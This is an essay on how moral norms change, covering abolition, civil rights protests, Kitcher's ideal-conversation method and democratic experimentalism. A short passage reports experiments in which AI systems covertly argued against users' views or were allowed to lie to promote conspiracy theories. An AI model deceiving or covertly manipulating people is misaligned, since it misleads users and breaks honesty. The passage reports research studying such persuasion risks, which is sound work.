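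This second objection is weaker than the first. Tam herself quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer, who claimed in 1805 that no British opponent of arbitrary power had "ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". He was exaggerating, but he would hardly have written this about a public that plainly knew slavery was wrong. People who call something a necessary evil have also judged it necessary, and self-interest can easily affect that judgment. A sugar merchant might have felt sorry for slaves and still overestimated what Britain would lose without them. That would be power bias, even if he said nothing about their fitness for freedom.

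### Honor as a cause of change

Tam thinks the main obstacle was a social norm. She uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, in which members of a group jointly commit themselves to their norms. On this account, an outsider who tells the group that a norm is immoral doesn't change what the members expect of each other. They need reasons from a fellow member that appeal to something they already share.

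The Quakers had opposed slavery for years on religious grounds, mostly among themselves, and other Britons ridiculed them. When some of them helped to found the abolition society in 1787, they addressed the public as fellow Britons instead. Both sides agreed that freedom was central to British honor, but defenders of the slave trade meant the freedom to buy and sell property, while abolitionists meant freedom from another person's arbitrary power.

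To show that their meaning was the British one, abolitionists could point to a court case that Sharp had supported. James Somerset, a slave, had escaped in London, and his owner wanted to ship him back to the colonies. In 1772 Lord Mansfield ruled for Somerset, and the public took this to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law. Campaigners called the planters "colonials", as if they were foreigners, and Sharp described slavery as a national sin.

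The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *The Honor Code* (2010) that honor drives moral revolutions. In one of his cases, foot-binding in China, many parents knew it was cruel to cripple their daughters but did it anyway because small feet were a sign of chastity and rank. As Tam reads him, Appiah regards honor as an emotion strong enough to make people do what they already think right. Tam goes further and holds that group membership gives people genuine reasons, which can compete with moral ones.

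An appeal to honor can support whichever norm a group admires, so if honor moved the British public, that helps explain why the norm changed but not why the change was progress. By Tam's own account, British ideas of honor supported the slave trade before they counted against it. She gives a similar example from the American South, where some restaurants and hotels lost money by turning away Black customers because other white people would have considered it disloyal to serve them.

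Tam accepts part of this criticism. She concedes that her kind of reasoning cannot start if everyone in a group is ignorant or afraid, and she thinks Mansfield would not have ruled as he did without the slaves' own resistance. Somerset's case reached the court only because he had run away. So Anderson was wrong to describe the campaign as a direct contest in which slaves took an equal part, but slaves still supplied much of what the campaigners knew and the case they relied on. Tam's account better explains how the cause spread among millions of people who had never met a slave.

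### An unlikely success

Both explanations can make abolition sound more certain than it was. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that, given the state of the world in the eighteenth century, the slave trade and slavery were very unlikely to end. Slavery was still profitable, and he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give it up. Earlier critics had attacked particular practices. The sixteenth-century friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans but did not start a movement against slavery everywhere.

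Brown thinks ideals were not enough, because the change also had to seem useful to important people. This fits Tam's emphasis on national honor, since antislavery gave British politicians a way to claim virtue for their empire.

Slaves had a much larger part in ending slavery itself. Brown treats Haiti as the exception among slave revolts, because the rebels there overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas. Elsewhere masters kept control by terror, and a slave who defied them could lose an ear or an arm, so Brown finds it extraordinary that there were any revolts at all.

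In Jamaica, the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe organized a refusal to work after Christmas 1831. Tens of thousands of slaves joined, the refusal became a revolt, and the colonial authorities killed hundreds of them. In August 1833, Parliament passed the law that ended slavery. The revolt made it hard to believe that slaves were content, and made slavery look dangerous and expensive to keep. Anderson's account depends on the first effect, but we can't tell from the order of events which effect mattered more to Parliament.

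### What sit-ins did to lunch counters

When protests reach some towns and not others, researchers can compare what happened next, although they can't rerun the 1830s without a revolt. On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. By mid-April, students had begun similar sit-ins in more than 60 Southern cities. Segregated lunch counters are a good test of whether protest changes norms because most rested on custom rather than law.

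Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, compared 334 Southern cities. Protesters might have chosen cities that were about to desegregate anyway, so they controlled for the strength of local civil rights groups, votes for segregationist candidates, Black incomes and many other differences. A sit-in multiplied the odds that a city's lunch counters would desegregate by the end of 1960 by about five. If a city without a sit-in had a 10% chance, a similar city with one would have had a chance of about 36%. Sit-ins in nearby cities also raised the odds, while the presence of an organized white segregationist group cut them by five-sixths.

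Store managers at first expected the protests to fade. When the protests continued, most managers were still reluctant to act alone. In Austin, two national chains refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they did not want to be singled out as "Yankee Merchants". In Nashville, six stores avoided this problem by desegregating on the same day, on a trial basis, without telling the press beforehand.

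The managers were cautious because they worried about what other white people expected, which supports Tam. But they began to negotiate because Black students had made it costly to carry on as usual, which supports Anderson. The Nashville trial was also a small experiment in living. However, the students had little part in most such negotiations, and established Black leaders usually spoke for them.

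This is some of the best evidence that protest can change a norm, and it concerns people who had money at stake. It does not show that any of them came to think segregation was wrong. Biggs and Andrews also note that downtown stores were unusually easy to disrupt. In *Three misconceptions about social change* (2026), the sociologist Francesca Polletta draws a similar lesson from later campaigns about factories. She reports that companies changed their labor and environmental standards when protests got wide media coverage, when governments also acted, or both.

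### What protests did to votes

Most people see protests only in the news. Wasow (2020) argues in *Agenda Seeding* that protesters who lack power can still influence the majority through the press, and that their tactics affect how reporters describe them. Knowing this, civil rights leaders often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose cities where they expected the police chief to lose his temper. Wasow predicted that peaceful protests would lead to coverage of rights, especially when the police attacked, and that violent protests would lead to coverage of disorder, even if the police were violent too.

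He tested this on Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, comparing counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election with counties that had none. By then the Democrats were the party of civil rights, so he used their share of the vote as a rough measure of support for civil rights. In counties that were at least 90% white, a nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while a nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

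Wasow used rainfall to rule out the possibility that violence had broken out mainly in places already turning against the Democrats. Rain keeps people indoors, and it falls on a place regardless of its politics. After Martin Luther King was assassinated in April 1968, there were 137 violent protests across the country. Wasow used rainfall in the week after the assassination to predict which counties would be near violence, and estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share that November by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rain in the days before the assassination had no detectable relation to the vote, and neither did rain later in April, when there were few protests.

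More conventional comparisons of the same counties gave a loss of less than 2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Wasow used a figure of about 2 points to simulate the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, who had narrowly lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulated elections. But Wasow assumed that all the votes Humphrey gained would have come from Nixon.

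Other evidence supports the same conclusion, with exceptions. Wasow cites an international comparison by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in which about 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26% of violent ones. Peaceful campaigns may be more common where success is easier, so tactics may not explain the whole gap. He also cites a study by Ryan Enos and colleagues, who found that a riot in Los Angeles made some voters more willing to support spending on schools. The peaceful Poor People's Campaign of 1968 had no discernible effect, on average, on the next two congressional elections, and in the South its protests were associated with lower turnout and a smaller Democratic share of the vote.

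In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos warns against applying Wasow's results to the present. The riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones, and they happened when racial tension was near its peak for the century.

A vote for a party is also weak evidence of a moral belief. In Wasow's opinion data, the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. That shows how quickly protest can get attention, but it doesn't show that moral beliefs changed, because a segregationist could have given the same answer.

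Wasow's results raise another problem for Anderson. The 1968 rioters had many of the same grievances as the 1963 marchers, and King's murder had not weakened their case. Yet white voters responded to the two in opposite ways. If protest is evidence about a norm, people should respond to what it reveals about the norm, but these voters seem to have responded largely to how the protesters behaved. Anderson could fairly answer that the voters judged the evidence badly. In that case, a society that wants to learn from protest also needs a press and a public that can distinguish a grievance from how people express it.

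### What protests did to attitudes

Surveys measure moral opinions more directly than votes do. *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Mazumder 2018) used survey answers from more than 150,000 people to look for effects that lasted about half a century. White people surveyed between 2006 and 2011 were more likely to support affirmative action if their county had seen a civil rights protest in the early 1960s. They were also more likely to be Democrats and expressed less resentment toward Black people.

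This finding, which would be impressive evidence of lasting moral change, has not held up well. In *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020) pointed out that Mazumder had not controlled for college education. Students led many of the protests, and college towns tend to be more liberal on race with or without protests. Mazumder's method gave a difference of 2 percentage points in support for affirmative action. Once Biggs and colleagues controlled for education and several other differences between counties, the difference fell to about 1 point, which could easily be chance. They tested nine combinations of attitudes and ways of measuring protest, and only one still showed a statistically significant effect.

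The protest data were also poor, because they came from one newspaper. In the spring of 1960, the *New York Times* reported no civil rights protests in 20 of 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins.

Biggs and colleagues suspect that the movement had a powerful influence on white opinion that a comparison of neighboring counties can't detect. In Birmingham and Selma, protesters hoped to provoke local police into violence that would shock people hundreds of miles away and force the federal government to act. If a march in Alabama changed minds in Ohio and Oregon equally, a comparison between the two states would show no effect.

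In *The Legitimacy of Protest* (2016), Andrews, Beyerlein and Farnum used a 1961 survey of nearly 700 white adults in the South. They found that the protests had won the sympathy of a small minority, mostly outside the Deep South and in counties where segregationist politicians were weaker and white moderates were active. These sympathizers probably had the least to fear from their neighbors if they spoke up.

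Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman found a similar split when they compared survey answers from before and after the start of the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Liberals and people with little racial prejudice came to think worse of the police and to see more discrimination against Black Americans. Conservatives and more prejudiced people changed their views only slightly, and those changes soon faded. The protests mainly moved people who were already close to agreeing with them, which could still help to change a norm if enough of those people stopped going along with the norm.

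### Whether argument works too

Moral argument may work better on other people than it did on slaveholders. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in 2020 with 1,332 university students. Half read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the other half one on charitable giving. In receipts from campus restaurants, the share of the first group's larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterward. The second group's share stayed at 52%. The drop is modest, but the students were spending their own money, and the study did not rely on them to report what they ate.

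Conversation can also reduce prejudice. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment in which canvassers in Miami talked to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked them to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to compare it with what transgender people go through. These voters became less prejudiced than others who had talked about recycling, and the difference lasted at least three months. The method resembles the table-turning that abolitionists tried on planters without success, but no one was asking the Miami voters to give up anything they owned.

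Vivid testimony persuades people less reliably than campaigners tend to assume. Polletta notes that personal stories often have no effect on people's opinions and sometimes backfire. They work better on people who expect entertainment rather than persuasion.

Researchers can now test argument on a large scale because AI systems can hold thousands of conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants, in which AI systems changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues 2026), AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people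 to give real money to Save the Children. Its advantage came mostly from how much information it could supply. After coaching, the human experts tied with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

In persuasion, information seems to matter more than any conversational technique. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not noticeably reduce the effect.

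The contrast is sharpest in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

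The open conversation also focused on the policy, while the hidden arguments appeared only when the subject came up, so the experiment does not show that honesty alone made the difference. But it shows that people can change their minds considerably when they sit through a sustained argument against their own view, even without any protest.

A change of mind is not necessarily an improvement. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers let the AI lie, it could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative. True arguments produced more of the very large changes, however, and a later correction could undo the effect of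 the false ones. Telling the AI to say only accurate things made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. Argument, like protest, seems to need some outside check on whether it is moving people toward the truth.

### People with something to lose

The people in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds. A student who accepts the argument about meat buys a different lunch, and a voter who changes his mind about an economic policy may never notice any effect on his own life. A planter who accepted the argument against slavery stood to lose much of his wealth and the good opinion of his neighbors. We can't assume that results from students and voters would hold for planters, but they do count against any general claim that argument fails without disruption.

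The experiments also gave the arguments a hearing, which powerful people can usually refuse. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot outside a study cannot make anyone have an openly persuasive conversation, and they think survey experiments therefore overstate the political risk. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had comparable effects outside research studies. Moral arguments that get a hearing in a seminar room could likewise be ignored on a plantation. An argument that would move someone by 21 points has no effect if he never listens to it, and Anderson defends disruption mainly because it makes people listen.

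Disruption and argument may therefore have different effects. Suppose the nursing home's assistants stop making telephone calls, and the managers agree to spend an afternoon going through the evidence on illness and staffing. The refusal got the managers to consider the evidence, but the evidence itself might change their minds. If they drop the rule that evening, an observer could not easily tell whether they were convinced or just wanted the calls to resume.

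A better test would randomly assign arguments to people who profit from a norm and then record what they do at their own expense. For example, some nursing home managers could hear a strong case against the sick-leave rule, some could face a refusal by their staff, and some could get both. The researchers would have to return after the refusal ended, because managers who had only given in to pressure would have reason to bring the rule back. The lunch counter study comes closest, since the store owners had money at stake, but it recorded whether they served Black customers and not whether they thought they should.

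## Kitcher's ideal conversation among everyone affected, 2021

Southern store owners desegregated their lunch counters only after students had risked arrest to make them negotiate. Kitcher thinks societies could learn such lessons sooner and with less suffering. In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) writes that he wants progress to become "less chancy and less bloody". He studied the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love, and looked for a procedure that could have brought about these changes faster.

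Kitcher set out his procedure in *Moral Progress* (2021), which grew out of lectures he gave in Munich two years earlier. He calls the procedure democratic contractualism. Like Anderson's contractualism, it judges norms by what people could agree to, and it gives everyone affected a part in reaching the agreement.

### The eleven principles

The method has eleven principles, which the philosopher Frederic Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists in full. In plain words, and in the order in which a society would use them, they are:

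1. A situation is a candidate for inquiry if some person or group resents the fact that accepted morality permits it.
2. A complaint is urgent if well-informed representatives of every perspective in the group, starting from sympathy with the people complaining, would agree that it is among those most in need of inquiry.
3. A society that can't examine every complaint has chosen well if it examines only urgent ones and never passes over a complaint that all the representatives would rank above one it took up.
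4. An urgent complaint should start a moral inquiry.
5. A proper moral inquiry is an ideal conversation about the situation.
6. In an ideal conversation, someone represents the perspective of each affected party, the participants consider only proposals and arguments that fit the best available information, and they engage with one another sympathetically.
7. People are justified in treating the situation as a problem if an ideal conversation would conclude that it is one.
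8. A proposed change is a justified solution if an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one, with the affected parties in both situations represented.
9. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of further justified solutions.
10. Even when nobody complains, a society should periodically ask whether it has good reason to treat some ways of life as unsuitable for some groups.
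11. If someone argues that the people complaining deserve no sympathy because they want a life unsuitable for people like them, that argument should itself become the subject of an inquiry.

The first principle is easy to satisfy. If a care assistant resents the sick-leave rule, the rule becomes a candidate for inquiry. If the home then drops the rule and a manager resents the change, that becomes a candidate too. Those using the method sort complaints afterward by asking what informed and sympathetic people would think of them.

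Kitcher's standard of sympathy is demanding. In her interview with him for Justice Everywhere, *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann reports that participants have to open their hearts to other people's needs and feelings. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. For example, a man who despises gay people has a stake in a discussion of their rights, but he cannot take part in the way Kitcher requires. Kitcher asks only that someone represent each perspective, so a more sympathetic person could speak for the man. But that person might misjudge what the man thinks, as Condorcet misjudged the slaves whose freedom he planned without consulting them.

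### Same-sex relationships, step by step

In the 1950s, West Germany, Britain and every American state punished sex between men. Gay men resented this, so the first principle would have made these laws candidates for inquiry. But a man who complained publicly was more or less confessing to a crime, so most kept quiet.

The next step is to decide whether the complaint is urgent. Informed and sympathetic representatives would have known that these laws sent men to prison and exposed others to blackmail, and they would probably have ranked the complaint among the most urgent. Britain came closest to holding such an inquiry. A government committee under John Wolfenden heard from police officers, doctors, clergy and a few gay men, and in 1957 it recommended decriminalizing private sex between consenting adult men. Parliament took ten years to do so, and only for England and Wales. Jaeggi (2025)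 notes in *Précis* that West Germany's law criminalizing homosexuality stayed in force until 1969, and that a modified version lasted until 1994.

An ideal conversation also has to use the best available information. Many people in the 1950s believed that homosexuality was an illness, and the American Psychiatric Association classified it as a mental disorder until 1973. In an ideal conversation, gay people would have helped examine that belief. Instead, activists had to disrupt the association's meetings before it gave them a place on the program. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke to his colleagues in a mask and under a false name because he feared for his career. After hearing from gay people, the association considered the evidence.

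Courts also made decisions without hearing from the people most affected. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld a state law against gay sex by one vote. Justice Lewis Powell, who believed he didn't know any gay people, voted with the majority. The court reversed itself in 2003.

The next question was whether same-sex couples should be able to marry. Kitcher's eighth principle requires someone to speak for people content with marriage as it was, as well as for the couples. Participants could test a prediction that same-sex couples would make bad parents. It is less clear how they should treat the claim that God forbids such marriages. Some would exclude it because it doesn't fit the best available information, but religious participants would dispute that, and the principle does not specify who decides.

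In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognize same-sex marriages. The Supreme Court required every state to allow them in 2015, and support reached 70% in 2021. Opinion changed a great deal, but the test in Kitcher's ninth principle is whether people would keep the change through further informed and sympathetic discussion. Polls can't establish that, because opinion can also change for bad reasons. In 1977, 43% of Americans told Gallup that gay relationships between consenting adults should be legal. Ten years later, during the AIDS epidemic, only 33% did. Participants in an ideal conversation would have taken the epidemic into account, but it is hard to see why they would have recommended imprisoning people for gay relationships.

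Kitcher regards the acceptance of same-sex relationships as an unusually fast case of moral progress, though it still took decades. As Anderson suggested, many of the conversations that changed people's minds probably happened in families after someone came out. These conversations didn't represent everyone affected, but the people in them usually cared about each other. This supports Kitcher's emphasis on sympathy more than his emphasis on including everyone.

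Kitcher knows that real history was messier than his method. He writes that if we compress the history and "focus only on the heroes", something close to the ideal conversation will emerge. But this version naturally looks like a conversation, because it leaves out events such as the 1969 riot at the Stonewall Inn, a gay bar in New York, after a police raid. Historians generally regard the riot as a turning point for the gay rights movement.

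### People who have accepted a low view of themselves

Kitcher's first nine principles rely on people to complain. Sometimes the oppressed complain and others ignore them, which he calls a problem of exclusion. In other cases they have adopted their society's view of them and do not complain, which he calls false consciousness. Benedict Lane's *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) discusses Kitcher's main example, the position of women in a patriarchal society. If women do not protest, even sympathetic men may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong.

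The tenth principle is meant to catch such cases. Suppose the nursing home's assistants believe that managers should plan shifts and that people like them should do as they are told. They may never complain about the sick-leave rule. Reviewers would periodically ask whether there is any good reason to keep assistants out of planning. Kitcher would rank such reviews by how much suffering and confinement each restriction would cause if it turned out to be unjustified.

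The eleventh principle applies when people do complain, but others cite the complainers' supposed defects as a reason not to listen. Some men argued that women were too delicate to vote, and many doctors thought gay people were too ill to judge their own lives. Kitcher would have society investigate these claims before anyone uses them to dismiss a complaint.

Lane thinks Kitcher's method works well when some members of a group protest and others ignore them. He doubts that it can deal with a society in which everyone accepts its restrictions. Kitcher denies that there is a moral truth independent of the procedure, and he says progress starts from limits that people feel confined by. Lane argues that if nobody feels confined, Kitcher has no problem to solve and so no reason to require a review.

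Kitcher could answer that the women came to accept their position because men controlled what they learned. Lane replies that a belief with a bad origin may still survive a fair discussion. The women might say that they would have come to the same view had they been completely free, and Kitcher cannot rule this out before the discussion. Lane concludes that Kitcher must either drop the duty to make progress when nobody complains or appeal to a moral standard outside his procedure.

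Kitcher could offer a more modest defense. People have often come to value freedoms that they or their parents once thought unsuitable for them, so a society has reason to suspect that some of its present restrictions are mistaken too. For a similar reason, auditors check accounts that nobody has questioned. Lane thinks it would be silly for individuals to deliberate periodically just to be safe, but an institution can do so with little effort. It can also try an alternative. The nursing home could let the assistants plan the shifts for two months and then see whether they wanted to hand the job back.

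### Whether power matters more than conversation

Three philosophers commented on Kitcher's lectures in the same book. Srinivasan, who had criticized *The Ethical Project*, titled her comment "The Limits of Conversation", and Susan Neiman titled hers "Progress, Regress, and Power". Kellogg quotes one commentator, who thought moral progress had often been "a history of power" more than of conversation, in which the powerful use their power against the oppressed until the oppressed manage to seize some of it. Kellogg also quotes the line "They didn't give us the vote. We took it" from a documentary on the campaign for women's votes.

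Kitcher could accept all of this as history, because he is recommending a better way to make progress in the future. According to Kellogg, he regards the failure to invite the suffragists into a conversation as an error that people could have corrected. But they would have needed a reason to do so. The method describes what a society should do once its members are willing to listen to one another. Someone like George Pullman, who refused even to submit his dispute to arbitration, would find no reason in it to start listening.

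The claim that power decided the outcome has a weakness too, because it doesn't explain why the suffragists' victory was better than their defeat would have been. Neiman (2023), in *Left Is Not Woke*, warns that if people give up the prospect of progress, politics becomes "nothing but a struggle for power." Even if Kitcher's method did not guide the struggle, people can use it to ask whether votes for women would survive an informed discussion between women and men, and whether excluding women from the vote would.

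Kellogg thinks both sides fail to explain how people give up firmly held preferences. Preferences rest on habits, and he doubts that discussion alone can change habits that a whole society shares. He thinks conflict can, partly by changing how people define the problem. Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872, and the Supreme Court rejected her appeal. During the First World War, women entered the workforce in large numbers, which made it harder to argue that they were too fragile for public life. American women won the vote in 1920.

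Kellogg's other example is assisted death. Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor, built a device that let patients end their own lives. At his 1999 trial, the two sides argued over whether a particular death was suicide or homicide, and the court convicted him. Kellogg thinks the case led people to consider a wider range of medical, legal and family questions, and many places now permit assisted death under set conditions.

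His account fits women's work during the war especially well, because people saw women doing what others had said they could not. But conflict does not always lead to agreement. Americans have fought over abortion for decades, and in 2022 the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right it had recognized in 1973. Kellogg contrasts that struggle with the more settled debate over assisted death but does not explain why the two differ. Kitcher might say that the debate over assisted death brought people closer to a sympathetic conversation, though this would need evidence.

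### Jaeggi on progress as learning

The third commentator was Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher at the Humboldt University of Berlin, who called her comment "Progress as the Dynamics of Crisis". She later developed her own theory in *Progress and Regression*. Like Kitcher, she thinks of progress as movement away from a problem, and she points out that the inventor of the wheel was not trying to build a racing car. She defines progress as a process in which a society keeps learning from its problems and crises. Regression occurs when something systematically blocks that learning.

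Jaeggi is especially interested in failures of the arrangements people rely on to solve problems. A nursing home that is short of staff one night has an ordinary problem, but if its rule for covering absences spreads illness and causes more absences, it has the kind Jaeggi has in mind. The managers would block learning if they punished everyone who pointed this out.

She also says more than Kitcher does about why change happens when it does. Movements need courage and determination, but they also depend on conditions they did not create, such as a crisis that weakens the existing order. Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, criticizes Kitcher for tracing social problems to individual selfishness, since altruistic people can also live with class inequality or institutional racism. For example, a kind supervisor may still have a budget that pays for too few assistants.

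Jaeggi judges a change by how it came about, without first deciding what a good result would be. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects that learning to solve problems better is neither enough for moral progress nor necessary for it. At the Wannsee Conference in 1942, Nazi officials applied what they had learned to the problem of murdering millions of Jews. Gay marriage was progress even if nobody became better at solving problems. People simply extended an existing institution to couples they had excluded for no good reason.

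Jaeggi could reply that the Nazis were blocking learning, because they shut out the experience of their victims. She could also say that people did learn something when they accepted gay marriage. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein (2025) says Jaeggi thinks they came to value marriage for more than having children and gave up rigid ideas about gender roles. But Fuerstein doubts that she can distinguish learning from its opposite without first judging the results. Opponents of immigration in the United States and Germany say they have learned from a failed experiment. Fuerstein thinks they are wrong, but he would explain why by criticizing their moral and factual views.

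Kitcher can deal with the Wannsee example more easily, since nobody who sympathetically represented the victims could endorse the plan. But this works only because he assumes from the start that everyone affected counts. Fuerstein prefers to follow Dewey and measure progress by how satisfied people are with their society when they think carefully, are well informed and sympathize with others. Kitcher requires nearly the same conditions for a conversation, whereas Fuerstein's Dewey applies them to people's experience of living under a norm.

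### Whether the conversation defines what is right

Lane draws on a distinction from John Rawls to ask whether the conclusion of Kitcher's ideal conversation is evidence about what is right, or is right because the conversation reached it. In the first case, the conversation is like a criminal trial, which can reach the wrong verdict about whether the defendant committed the crime. In the second, it is like a fair lottery, which can't pick the wrong winner because the draw is what makes someone the winner.

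Lane reads Kitcher as treating the conversation more like a lottery. Kitcher writes that justification "emerges from the process of moral inquiry", and he defines progress by what people would keep if they continued to follow the method. He therefore doesn't have to explain how anyone could know the ultimate goals of morality, but Lane thinks he also can't explain why progress matters morally. Kitcher says that people invented morality to deal with altruism failures, which make life unpleasant and interfere with their plans. Lane replies that this shows why the method is useful, but that people campaigned against slavery because they thought it was wrong.

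Lane suggests that a better version might start from the things people create together. Money and marriages are real, though they exist only because people take part in shared practices, and perhaps moral facts exist in a similar way. But slaveholding societies also had shared practices, so Lane would still need to explain why some practices create moral facts and others don't.

A simpler difficulty is that the participants need reasons for their conclusion. Suppose they support same-sex marriage because it would greatly benefit the couples and do little harm to anyone else. Those reasons seem to make the change right, and the conversation only helps people to see them. Kitcher could answer that people can't decide how much weight each reason deserves until they have heard from everyone affected. This is plausible for the sick-leave rule, which affects the assistants, managers and residents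 in different ways, but less so for torture, since nobody needs to consult the torturer to know that it is wrong.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already proposed a similar test. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it. Like Kitcher, he wanted people to hold real discussions rather than have a philosopher imagine the result. Lane notes that they differ about where the rules of discussion come from. Habermas thought that anyone who seriously argues presupposes these rules. Kitcher draws his rules from the history of moral change and expects people to keep improving them. He therefore doesn't have to show that a slaveholder accepts the rules by arguing, but he also can't accuse a slaveholder who rejects them of contradicting himself.

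Nobody has ever held a fully ideal conversation or could observe an endless series of them. Kitcher recognizes that people can't assemble a group every time they face a moral problem, so he advises them to "follow the contours of the conversation the pertinent group would have". But a slaveholder who followed this advice might imagine contented slaves telling him what he wanted to hear. A real discussion that includes the people affected is better evidence, even if it falls short of Kitcher's standard.

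It is easier to show that a past decision was badly made than to show that a new one would last forever. If a country banned same-sex marriage again, the ban alone would not show that allowing these marriages had been a mistake, because supporters of same-sex marriage could say the ban came from a poor discussion. But anyone can check how the old laws were made. The lawmakers mostly did not listen to gay people, and their medical beliefs were often false. That is a good reason to distrust the old norm, even without knowing exactly what an ideal conversation would have concluded.

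Kitcher wants governments to use his approach. In *The Rich and the Poor* (2025), he argues for bringing ethical inquiry back into politics and policymaking. He told Hermann that technology could help people hold the necessary conversations, and that he would accept social experiments if every participant gave informed consent. He also thought French President Emmanuel Macron had made a good start with the Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lottery questioned experts and drew up proposals. Kitcher would like similar groups to meet all over the world and then talk to one another. But the French convention could only make recommendations, and the government later weakened or rejected many of them.

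## Experiments on whole populations by platforms and experts, 1998 to 2026

Two American law professors, Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel, described a form of government in which local groups would try out their own proposals instead of only recommending them. Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, drew on pragmatism and on the way manufacturers learn by comparing their methods with their rivals'. Democratic experimentalism is government by local trials whose participants help set the aims, compare results and revise the rules. It works in a cycle:

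1. A central authority sets broad goals and lets local bodies decide how to pursue them.
2. Each local body tries its own solution and reports how it turned out.
3. The center compares the results, so that those who did badly can learn from those who did well.
4. The center revises its goals and minimum standards, and the cycle begins again.

A company with forty nursing homes, for example, could let the staff of each home write their own sick-leave rule. After comparing illness and uncovered shifts across the homes for a year, the company might forbid any rule that had led assistants to work with a fever. Sabel and Simon, in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, stress that the center, here the company, also measures local bodies' performance in ways meant to keep them learning and to improve the standards.

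### School councils and police meetings in Chicago

In 1988 the *Chicago Tribune* published an investigation that called the city's public schools the worst in America. The same year, a state law gave each school an elected council, made up mostly of parents, that hired the principal and approved the school's improvement plan. In the 1990s the police began holding monthly neighborhood meetings, where residents and officers chose local problems to work on and reviewed what they had tried.

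The political scientist Archon Fung studied both reforms. In *Deliberative Democracy, Chicago Style* (1999), he explains that the school board trained council members to choose principals and plan budgets, and held each school accountable for its results. In *Empowered Participation*, he reports that people in poor neighborhoods took part at least as much as people in wealthy ones. He also credits the meetings with safer streets and better schools, but this effect is harder to establish because crime was falling in most large American cities, and in 1995 the state gave the mayor control of the school system.

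Critics say that such schemes overlook unequal power. Fung and Wright take this objection seriously in *Deepening Democracy*: powerful people may dominate a local meeting, or bypass it when it decides against them. High attendance in poor neighborhoods only partly answers the objection. Wesley Skogan, who evaluated the policing program for years, found that homeowners were overrepresented at the meetings and Latino residents underrepresented. Comparing results does not solve the problem either. A center that compared the forest committees in India and Nepal by tree cover would have chosen as models some that banned gathering firewood.

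### Facebook's News Feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. It did not tell them, whereas Chicago's residents had at least known that their city was trying something new. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) examines whether moods spread between people who are not in direct contact. Software hid some posts containing a positive word from one group and some containing a negative word from another. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction.

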